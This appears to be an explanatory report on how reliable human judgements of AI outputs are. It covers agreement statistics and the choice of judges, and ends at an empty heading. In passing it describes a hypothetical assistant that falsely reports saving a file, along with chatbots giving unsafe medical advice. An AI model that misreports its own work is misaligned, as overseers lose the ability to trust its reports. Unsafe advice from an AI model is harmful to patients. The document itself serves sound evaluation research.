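# How reliable are human judgements about AI outputs? Specifying the judges, the inputs and the period

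## What is a judgement about an AI output, and what must be specified before it can be checked?

A judgement about an AI output is a person's decision that something an AI system has produced (an answer, a summary, a piece of code, a record of actions) has or lacks some property, such as being correct, helpful, harmful or deceptive. AI companies collect these judgements in very large numbers, and academic researchers and government testing bodies also collect them. Much of what we can say about how a chatbot behaves depends on these judgements, because no instrument measures a property like harmfulness directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the task with measuring ideology or media bias in the social sciences, because in both cases the concepts are abstract, people dispute their meaning, and there are no universally agreed labels to check a measurement against.

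In this report, the judge is the human who labels, rates or compares outputs, and a model that does the same work is an automated judge. The input is the prompt, conversation or task that the AI system received. The item is what the judge is shown, which may be one output, two outputs side by side or a whole transcript, together with any context. The criterion is the property being judged, with its written definition. The observation window is the part of the system's behaviour, and the period of the judge's own time, that the judgement is based on.

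### The forms a judgement takes, and their uses

The simplest judgement is a label, which puts the item into a category such as safe or unsafe. In HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria, physicians marked each criterion they judged as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 60,896 of these labels, by 186 physicians. A score places the item on a scale. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians to score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on qualities including medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and to mark yes or no for invented facts, so one questionnaire can collect both scores and labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, add judgements of frequency to those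 of kind and magnitude. Counting the demeaning phrases in an output is a judgement of frequency.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, cites earlier work in which people made such choices faster than they gave scale ratings and agreed with each other more. But a choice only ranks the two outputs and doesn't show whether both are bad. The rankings can also be inconsistent if the judge changes criterion between pairs. For example, someone might prefer sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, then C to A for its fluency, without misjudging either property.

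Judging a whole transcript is different from judging a single message, because the property being judged may be visible only across several messages. For example, an assistant might report early in a long session that it has saved a file, then recreate the file from scratch forty steps later without comment. Neither message is alarming by itself. A judge can call the report false only after reading both messages and remembering the first, and even then may not know whether to call it deceptive.

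The harm from an error depends on how the judgement is used. When researchers compare two systems, errors that affect both equally may have little effect on the ranking. Errors don't cancel in this way when a developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and wrongly calling it safe usually does more harm than wrongly calling it unsafe. In one common training method, developers collect many pairwise choices, fit a second model to predict which output a judge would prefer, and adjust the system until its outputs score well with that second model. Training then rewards whatever the judges overrate. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, point out that even a single mislabelled example can lead to model errors and misleading benchmarks.

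Researchers also use human judgements to check automated judges, which now do much of the grading that would take people too long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 separate criteria. The researchers first tested the grader on 3,000 HealthBench cases for which 6,200 physician grades existed. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.707 on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and equals 1 when two sets of labels match exactly. Whether 0.707 is good depends on how well physicians agree with each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, had two separate groups of physicians, 90 in one and 45 in the other, grade the same material, and used the agreement between the groups as a realistic reference point. Its automated judge scored 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against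 the other, so an automated judge's score depends partly on who supplied the labels.

### "This output is misleading" and "this system misleads"

An output claim concerns a single output, so anybody who doubts that an answer is misleading can reread it, ask for the criterion and argue. A system claim concerns what the system tends to do. It generalises over inputs nobody has tried, over repeated samples (a chatbot can give different answers to the same question), and over time, as the developer updates the model and users change what they ask.

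*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) proposes that every evaluation measures some amount of a concept in instances from a population. An output claim needs only the concept and an instance, while a system claim also needs the amount and the population. Drawing conclusions about the population from the instances requires statistical inference, which careful reading cannot replace.

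*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) shows how many assumptions that step requires. A physician-led team put 222 questions to four chatbots and evaluated the 888 answers. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% to 13%. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these percentages are out of date. Each of the 888 labels is an output claim. The abstract also suggests that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice. That follows only if the 222 questions resemble what patients ask, each chatbot's single answer to a question resembles what it would say on another occasion, and the version tested resembles the version in use. These assumptions may well be true, but the labels do not establish them.

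A single misleading output refutes the claim "this system never misleads", but it is very weak evidence for "this system usually misleads". A low rate of misleading outputs across the system also doesn't show that the answer a particular person received was not misleading.

The population is even harder to sample before a system is released to the public. Wallach and colleagues note that evaluators cannot sample outputs from use that has not happened, and cannot simply replay messages that users sent to another system, because what a user writes next depends on the system's last reply. Evaluators often simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

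### A worked example: "the assistant gives safe medical advice"

In this invented example, we decide in advance that the sentence counts as true if the judges flag no more than one item in a hundred as unsafe.

Patients read 200 replies to ordinary health questions, one at a time, and flag one of them. Physicians read the same 200 replies and flag nine. One of the nine recommends ibuprofen for a headache to a man who had mentioned in passing that he takes a blood thinner. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, but the patients saw a courteous answer with the correct dose. The sentence is therefore true with patients as judges and false with physicians as judges.

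The result can also change if the patients judge replies to different inputs. Suppose the 200 questions come from people trying to get a dangerous answer out of the assistant, for instance by asking "for a story" how much paracetamol a character could swallow. Some of the replies go wrong in ways that people can notice without medical training. The patients flag a dozen replies, which makes the sentence false.

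The last case keeps the patients and the ordinary questions but extends the observation window from one reply to a month of use. A woman asks about her headache every other morning, and each time the assistant suggests a painkiller and some rest. Each reply is fine on its own. But by the end of the month she has taken painkillers on half the days, a habit that can cause headaches if it continues, and the assistant has never suggested that she see a doctor. Patients who read 200 such months, with one person's month as each item, flag ten of them, so the sentence is false again.

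The ibuprofen reply was unsafe even though the patients missed it. Their exercise recorded only what they flagged, which was one reply in 200. Someone who reads only that "human evaluators found the advice safe" cannot tell which of the four exercises took place. Such a claim can be checked once it states who judged, what inputs and items the judgement was based on, and what period it covered.

Published studies include examples of each of these changes. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants evaluated medical answers that came either from doctors on an online platform or from a language model. A physician had labelled the AI answers as high or low accuracy. On average, participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as well as the doctors' answers. Afolabi and colleagues showed the same 90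 chatbot answers to five physicians and ten lay people, but asked the physicians about accuracy and harm and the lay people about trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. This suited the study's purpose, which was to compare expert assessment with lay trust. But because the criterion changed along with the judges, a gap between the two groups could come from either.

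Chouldechova and colleagues warn that using the results of red teaming (a deliberate search for failures) to estimate how often a deployed system stereotypes people will vastly overestimate the rate. Wallach and colleagues still consider adversarial inputs the right population when the aim is to build protections, but they recommend typical use when the question is what an ordinary user will meet. They add that outputs from one period can represent typical use, provided that use does not look dramatically different at other times.

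All three specifications assume a criterion, and "safe" is too broad to be one. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) makes this point about "reasoning", "fairness" and "creativity", which each have several reasonable definitions, and tests whether AI tools can help researchers write explicit specifications of such concepts. Without a written specification, judges have to choose a definition themselves. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used stereotyping benchmarks for which crowdworkers had to decide on their own whether a factually true generalisation about a social group is a stereotype. The crowdworkers may have given contradictory answers even if they all understood the sentences correctly.

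### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which judgements stay the same when the judge, the sample of items or the occasion changes. Validity is the extent to which a judgement captures the property it is meant to capture. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4 °C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. But if its scale were printed two degrees too high, every reading would be wrong by nearly the same amount. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the distinction to automated judges. It classes random error, which makes results inconsistent from one application to the next, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, or bias, as a problem of validity.

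In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff further divides reliability into three senses, each defined by the source of trouble it detects.

Stability means that a judge gives the same answers when shown the same items again. Chew and colleagues imagine an unstable judge who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in another, perhaps from fatigue. In another of their examples, a person marks "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" as false both times, which is stable but incorrect.

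Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is the agreement of different judges who work independently from the same written instructions. A second judge with medical knowledge would catch the vitamin D error, or at least disagree with the first judge. Evidence of reproducibility is stronger than evidence of stability because comparing judges reveals each judge's own inconsistency as well as the differences between them.

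Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard. It would be the strongest evidence, but such standards are rare, and Krippendorff observes that where one exists there is little point in asking people to judge, except to test them on a small sample. For that reason Krippendorff, both alone and with Hayes, settles on testing reproducibility. AI evaluation has trusted standards for some tasks, such as sums with a known answer, but for "misleading" or "harmful" the standard is generally another set of human judgements. When physicians' labels serve as the standard for lay people or for an automated judge, the result is closer to reproducibility between two kinds of judge than to accuracy. The physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* had an overall disagreement rate of 22.5% among themselves.

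Researchers usually measure agreement between judges with kappa, alpha or the intraclass correlation, but these numbers mean little unless the judges worked independently. Krippendorff lists ways to get high agreement that doesn't show whether other judges would repeat the result: recruiting close acquaintances or people with a stake in the outcome, training the judges thoroughly without recording how, or letting them discuss doubtful cases until they reach consensus. A full description of the judges therefore includes their training and any shared understanding they had developed.

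Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity. If judges are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. Chew and colleagues would qualify this for subjective matters such as offensiveness, where two people may each apply a coherent standard of their own. Consistent judgements can also be wrong. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. Judges of AI outputs may all be misled by the same fluent prose, or all lack the same piece of medical knowledge. The instructions can also be at fault. Suppose a guideline defines a misleading answer as one that contains a false statement. Judges who follow it will agree perfectly, both today and next month, in passing an answer about ibuprofen that contains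 only true statements but omits the warning about blood thinners.

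## How is agreement between judges calculated, and what do the numbers mean?

The simplest way to measure agreement between two judges is to count the items they label alike and divide by the number of items. This is percent agreement, or observed agreement:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items that both judges label alike}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of items. If two physicians read 100 chatbot answers and give 70 of them the same label, $P_o$ is 0.70.

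Judges can also agree by chance. Two people who chose between "safe" and "unsafe" by tossing coins would agree on about half the items, and with three equally likely labels they would agree on about a third. Chance agreement is even higher when one label is far more common than the others. So 70% agreement can be impressive in one study and no better than chance in another. Carletta (1996) urged computational linguists to adopt the kappa statistic from content analysis, a field in which people code texts by hand. According to Artstein and Poesio, kappa quickly became the standard measure in computational linguistics.

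### Kappa and agreement by chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two judges and unordered labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement the judges reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often.

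To find $P_e$, imagine that each judge keeps their usual mix of labels but hands them out without looking at the items:

$$P_e = \sum_{c} p_{1c}\, p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of items to which judge 1 gave label $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the same share for judge 2. Their product is the probability that both would give an item label $c$ by chance, and the sum is over all labels.

Now suppose two judges label 100 outputs as safe or unsafe. The table shows two possible results.

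| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say "safe" | 45 | 90 |
| Both judges say "unsafe" | 45 | 0 |
| Only judge 1 says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Only judge 2 says "unsafe" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In case A, each judge says "safe" 50 times and "unsafe" 50 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

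In case B, each judge says "safe" 95 times and "unsafe" 5 times. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly higher than the judges' actual agreement of 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

We should expect results like Case B when harmful outputs are rare. Both judges would report that 5% of the outputs are unsafe, but they flagged entirely different outputs. A developer who wanted to fix the unsafe outputs, or train a filter on them, would have ten examples, all disputed.

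### The dispute over rare labels

The table's last row uses a different idea of chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 to overcome what he considers kappa's weaknesses. In AgreeStat's chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, he objects that Cohen's $P_e$ is a probability of agreement only if the two judges' labels are independent. Competent judges labelling the same items don't produce independent labels, because the items influence both judges. He also doubts that $P_e$ describes anything that happened while the judges were working. Some of their agreements may have been lucky, but 90.5% is surely too large a share.

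AC1 has the same form as kappa, with a different chance term:

$$AC_1 = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{c} \pi_c (1-\pi_c)$$

Here $q$ is the number of possible labels, and $\pi_c$ is the share of items given label $c$, averaged over the two judges. With two labels, the chance term simplifies to $2\pi(1-\pi)$. It is 0.5 when the labels are equally common and falls towards zero as one label's share approaches 100%, whereas kappa's chance term rises towards one. In case B it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

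AC1 addresses a real problem with kappa, which can be low when one label is rare even if the judges are accurate. If two judges each label 95% of the unsafe outputs and 95% of the safe outputs correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, their kappa will be about 0.81 when half the outputs are unsafe but about 0.45 when only 5% are. The judges are equally accurate and agree on 90.5% of the items in both cases, so the lower kappa is not a sign of careless judging.

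I think kappa's fall is still informative, though, because the judges' "unsafe" labels have become much less trustworthy even though the judges haven't changed. When 5% of the outputs are unsafe, half of the "unsafe" labels these judges give are mistakes, because the 5% of safe outputs they mislabel are as numerous as the 95% of unsafe outputs they label correctly.

AC1 can also be badly misleading for someone who wants to know whether judges can recognise rare harms. Suppose one judge flags five outputs in 100, and the other marks everything "safe" without reading. They agree on 95% of the outputs, and their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is about 0.95.

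Both coefficients need to be read alongside the counts. The most direct figure is the share of one judge's "unsafe" labels that the other judge also gave, which is 45 out of 50 in case A and none out of five in case B. The counts also show how few outputs determine kappa in case B. If both judges had flagged three of the ten disputed outputs, kappa would have been about 0.42 instead of −0.05. Evaluators can get a steadier estimate by adding outputs that an earlier screening marked as probably harmful, but kappa then describes agreement on that enriched sample, not in ordinary use.

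### More judges, ordered labels and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two judges. Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups in 1971, which is based on pairs of judges. For each item $i$, it takes the share of pairs that agree:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{c} n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

The symbol $k$ is the number of judges per item, and $n_{ic}$ is the number of judges who gave item $i$ the label $c$. If two of three judges say "safe" and one says "unsafe", $P_i$ is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third, because one of the three possible pairs agrees. The mean of $P_i$ over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is

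$$P_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of all labels, from all judges together, that were $c$. These two numbers go into the same fraction as before.

Fleiss' kappa differs from Cohen's in more than the number of judges, because it pools the judges' labels to calculate chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio explain that it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which pools the labels of two judges. Many papers that report "kappa" for several judges are therefore not reporting a generalisation of Cohen's measure. The numerical difference is often tiny. In one of their examples, with 70% agreement on 100 items, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi is 0.341. But Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement for the particular judges who took part, while the pooled version estimates it for arbitrary judges. The pooled version therefore seems the better match if we want to know whether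 other people would repeat the labels.

So far every disagreement has counted equally. This is a poor fit for ordered labels, since judges who choose "safe" and "borderline" are closer than judges who choose "safe" and "unsafe". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version with partial credit:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,d} w_{cd}\, o_{cd}}{\sum_{c,d} w_{cd}\, p_{1c}\, p_{2d}}$$

The symbol $o_{cd}$ is the share of items that judge 1 labelled $c$ and judge 2 labelled $d$. The weight $w_{cd}$ is 0 when the labels match and increases with the size of the disagreement. In a worked example from Artstein and Poesio, two judges sort 100 utterances into three types, one of which lies halfway between the other two. They agree on 88 utterances, disagree fully on six (weight 1) and disagree by half a step on another six (weight 0.5). The weighted disagreement is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 100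 = 0.09, against 0.49 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.09 / 0.49, or about 0.82, compared with 0.80 for unweighted kappa.

Researchers who use weighted kappa have to choose the weights. On a five-point scale, linear weights count a gap of four points four times as heavily as a gap of one point, and quadratic weights count it sixteen times as heavily. The same ratings can produce quite different kappas, so readers need to know which weights the researchers used.

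Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When every item has the same number of ratings, $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two ratings in the data set. If ratings of the same item are as far apart on average as ratings picked at random, alpha is 0.

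The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, so scores of 3 and 5 are at distance 4. For ordered categories, it depends on how many of the ratings in the data lie between the two categories. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. The calculation excludes items with only one rating and uses all the others, even if each judge rated only some of them. This is convenient for large evaluations in which no physician could read everything.

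For two judges, unordered labels and no missing labels, alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi. Artstein and Poesio show this by deriving alpha step by step, and the small correction that separates the two vanishes as the number of items or judges grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, mistakenly describes alpha in this case as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa. The difference between kappa and pi rarely matters in practice when labels are balanced. In Gwet's example of 100 items with 75% agreement and a fairly even split of labels, kappa is 0.51, and Scott's pi and AC1 are both 0.50.

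Raw agreement can be much higher than alpha. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed human judgements from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' replies and choose one or declare a tie. Across 761 comparisons with at least two human judges each, accuracy among the humans was 0.827, but alpha was only 0.478. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the difference to chance agreement. Part of it may also come from how the two figures were calculated. Accuracy compared each judge with the majority vote, which that judge's own vote may have helped to decide, while alpha compared judges with each other. Alpha also treated a tie and a choice of one reply as a smaller disagreement than choices of opposite replies.

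The table below draws mainly on James's comparison of the measures.

| Measure | Suitable data | Judges | Can some ratings be missing? | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Unordered labels | Pairs | No | Includes lucky agreement |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two | No | Falls when one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered labels | Two | No | Depends on the chosen weights |
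| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels | Three or more | No, each item needs the same number | Falls when one label dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ranks or scores | Two or more | Yes | Depends on the chosen distance |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels (AC2 for ordered ones) | Two or more | Yes | Can be high when judges never agree on a rare label |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | Yes | Has several forms with different meanings |

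### Scores, and the reliability of an average

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, for numerical scores. It treats the score that judge $j$ gives to item $i$ as a sum of parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The term $a_i$ is how far item $i$ lies above or below it, $b_j$ is how generous or strict judge $j$ is, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains, such as a lapse of attention or a particular judge's dislike of a particular answer. Each of these three terms has a variance, written $\sigma^2_a$, $\sigma^2_b$ and $\sigma^2_e$. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items, and its forms differ in what they count as error:

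$$ICC(1,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_w}$$

$$ICC(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_e}$$

$$ICC(3,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e}$$

ICC(1,1) is for studies in which a different random set of judges rates each item. Differences in strictness can't then be separated from other error, so $\sigma^2_w$ includes both. ICC(2,1) is for studies in which the same judges rate every item and represent a larger population of possible judges. Differences in strictness count as error. ICC(3,1) is for studies in which the judges are the only ones of interest. It excludes constant differences in strictness, so it measures consistency, not agreement on the exact score. Researchers can also separate out other sources of variance, such as the occasion of rating.

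A 1 in the second position in the brackets means the figure applies to a single judge's score. ICC(1,k), ICC(2,k) and ICC(3,k) apply to the mean of $k$ judges' scores, and their formulas divide every error term by $k$.

Averaging helps because one judge's errors partly cancel another's. Suppose real differences between items and errors have the same variance, say 1 each. A single judge's reliability is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. If we average three judges whose errors are unrelated, the error variance falls to one third, and reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly:

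$$r_k = \frac{k\, r_1}{1 + (k-1)\, r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of one judge and $r_k$ is the reliability of the mean of $k$ judges. If one judge has a reliability of 0.50, the mean of three judges has a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five language models read interviews with mathematics teachers and wrote one-sentence interpretations of what a speaker was trying to convey. Trained evaluators then scored 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The reliability of a single evaluator's scores, ICC(3,1), was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. For the mean of three evaluators' scores, the figures rose to 0.782 and 0.744, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

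Both sets of numbers describe the same ratings, and which one matters depends on whether the scores are averaged. Han and colleagues analysed the mean of three scores, so the higher figures apply to their results. Anyone who copied the procedure with one evaluator per sentence to save money should expect a reliability of about 0.5.

Four evaluators took part, and a rotating group of three scored each sentence. A sentence could therefore score higher partly because its group happened to be more generous, but ICC(3,k) does not count differences in generosity as disagreement. James's guide recommends the one-way form, ICC(1,k), when the judges change from item to item, and that form would probably have given somewhat lower values.

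At the other extreme, Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100, and reports an ICC(2,k) of 0.996, which is the reliability of the average of the nine scores. The individual judges were also reliable. Working backwards through the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.965 for one judge, which is consistent with the average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of judges. The high ICC(2,k) alone doesn't show this, because nine people with a single-judge reliability of only 0.50 would reach 0.90 together.

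An ICC this close to 1 still partly reflects how much the answers vary in quality. If some are obviously correct and others are gibberish, $\sigma^2_a$ is large, and even rough scoring yields a high ICC. The same judges would get a lower ICC on answers that were all fairly good. Averaging also removes only errors that the judges do not share, so a shared bias towards fluent prose would remain.

### Why correlation is not agreement

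A correlation coefficient measures how closely two judges' scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only how the scores rank the items. All three can be high even when the judges give different scores.

If one physician scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same score. ICC(3,1) is also 1, because it ignores the constant gap of two points. ICC(2,1), which counts the gap as error, is 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is 0, because the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer equals the average across all pairs of scores in the set.

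The gap doesn't matter if a developer only wants the best answer, because the physicians agree on which one that is. But if the developer accepts every answer that scores at least 3, the first physician's scores let one through and the second's let through all three.

Tiwari reported correlation, average error and bias separately when comparing two small automated judges with the human average. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, had a correlation of 0.275 with the human scores. Its average error was 27.7 points, and its scores were 23.0 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove the overall bias but leave the correlation at 0.275, so the judge would still be poor at telling better answers from worse ones. Neither the correlation nor the average error shows how much of the error comes from this easily corrected bias.

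### Where the thresholds come from

The most quoted scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described these limits as arbitrary and did not base them on evidence about the consequences of disagreement.

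In his textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. This advice is more useful than a list of adjectives because it covers what to do with the data, but the exact numbers are conventions too. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, say that how much agreement a study needs depends on its purposes.

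Another problem with fixed thresholds is that the same value can mean different things in different cases, as the examples above show. On the Landis and Koch scale, case B is "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Artstein and Poesio cite work in which the choice between separate and pooled chance terms moved the same data across the 0.67 threshold. For the ICC, James notes that medical and psychological researchers often treat values above 0.75 as strong. Han and colleagues accordingly call 0.782 "good" and 0.744 "acceptable", although a difference of 0.04 in a sample of 60 sentences could easily be due to chance. James also describes a proposal by other researchers to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and instead compare agreement with the level reached when the study is repeated.

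### What to report

A coefficient from one sample of items is an estimate, so James recommends giving a confidence interval with it. In case A, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the true value could lie anywhere from just above Krippendorff's lower cut-off to well above his higher one. A p-value is much less helpful, because it can show that judges agree more than they would by chance, but that is a very low standard for people who have read the same instructions.

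One common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap. Tiwari drew 5,000 new samples from the 300 answers, allowing the same answer to appear more than once, and recalculated each statistic for every sample. For LLaMA-3-8B, the middle 95% of the resulting correlations lay between 0.145 and 0.405. This range shows how much the correlation might change with other answers of the same kind, but not with nine other people judging them, because every sample used the same human judges.

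Papers should also give the frequency of each label, the number of judges per item, any missing ratings, and the exact coefficient with its weights or distance. When 90% agreement is the only result a paper reports, readers need the label frequencies to tell case A from case B. According to James, a review of 591 language datasets found that quality control was inconsistent and that many of the papers reported kappa without considering label imbalance, sample size or the judges' expertise.

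James also recommends examining where the judges disagree, by label and by subgroup. Two teams might both report a kappa of 0.60. The first team's disputed items are spread across every topic, as they would be if the judges were tired or guessing. Nearly all of the second team's are answers about medication that one judge considers unsafe whenever they omit a dose limit. The second team can probably settle most of its disagreements by adding a sentence about dose limits to the instructions.

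## Who should the judges be, and how much does the choice change the result?

Agreement coefficients measure agreement among the judges who took part. If five cardiologists reach a kappa of 0.80, other cardiologists with the same instructions would probably give similar labels, but nurses or patients might not. An evaluation protocol should state which population the judges represent, what expertise they have, how the researchers selected, screened, trained and paid them, and what language they worked in. It should also state how many judges there were, whether they had ties to the system's developer, and whether they could use AI tools.

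### How each detail can change the verdict

The label "lay people" covers very different populations. The ten lay judges who rated medical answers for Afolabi and colleagues were about 25 on average. Nine lived in Europe, and all ten either had a degree or were studying for one. They poorly represent elderly patients and people who find medical text hard to read.

Recruiting judges online doesn't guarantee a representative group. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites 2016 figures showing that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were disproportionately white and young. It adds that researchers often don't limit how many items one worker may label, so a few prolific people can supply most of the labels. A protocol should therefore report how many judges there were and how the items were divided among them.

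Screening can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not and 80.8% for local students with that expertise. The researchers suspect the recruitment platform's description of "English language" expertise did not make clear that they wanted people who had studied linguistics. They could discover the problem because the task had correct answers. If they had asked people to judge whether outputs were harmful, they would have reported the self-declared experts as experts.

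More careful screening is slow. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) needed judges whose partners had used technology to spy on or harass them. The researchers asked 1,133 people on Prolific, another recruitment platform, about bad experiences with technology, without mentioning abuse by partners in case this influenced the answers. They identified 141 survivors from the descriptions, of whom 114 completed the main survey and passed its quality checks.

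Training teaches judges to apply a definition, but a short session may not be enough. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked untrained people to tell human writing from the output of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The judges did no better than chance, and three short forms of training raised accuracy to 55% at most. Training also makes judges less representative of ordinary users, because somebody who has spent a day learning to spot missing safety warnings reads an answer differently. Judges may also change with practice, even if nobody trains them.

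Pay affects who accepts the work and how carefully they do it. A fixed fee per item rewards speed, and a hurried judge is more likely to miss an omission than a spelling mistake. Judges in the abuse study earned $3.50 for rating five answers, at $14 an hour, which allows about three minutes per answer. One answer was 692 words long, which would take most people about three minutes just to read. The study did not vary the pay, so we can't tell whether a higher fee would have changed the ratings.

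Language can produce disagreements that look like mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan workers who seemed to label images wrongly because the Spanish translations of some English labels covered slightly different sets of objects. Similarly, judges who read an AI system's answers in translation may be reacting to the translator's choice of words.

Judges who work for the developer may want the system to do well, and judges on the research team may have expectations of their own. The fifteen physicians in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* were co-authors of the paper, but they did not collect the answers and did not know which chatbot had written each one. This prevented them from favouring a brand, but any general expectation that chatbots give bad advice could still have affected their judgements.

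### Judges who use AI tools

A judge who asks a chatbot for the verdict is no longer independent. Suppose two judges label every item "safe" or "unsafe" by tossing a coin. Their expected kappa is 0. Now suppose both paste the same half of the items into the same chatbot, which gives each label equally often, and copy its answers. They will agree on about 75% of all items and their kappa will rise to about 0.50, although neither has judged anything. If researchers then use these labels to test an automated judge built on the same chatbot, the automated judge will appear to agree well with people.

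Researchers can try to detect this. The abuse study included attention checks and questions designed to reveal AI use, and two of its authors reviewed every response. They removed 189 responses from the screening survey and five from the main one, but those totals do not separate AI use from inattention. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the harder case where there are no trusted answers to check suspicious labels against.

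It is sometimes sensible to let judges use AI tools. Someone checking an answer about ibuprofen, for example, might judge it better after using an AI search tool to find the official list of drug interactions. The protocol should say which tools the judges could use and for what. Judges still make the decision themselves when they use AI to look up a fact, but not when they ask it whether the answer is safe.

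### The same outputs with different judges

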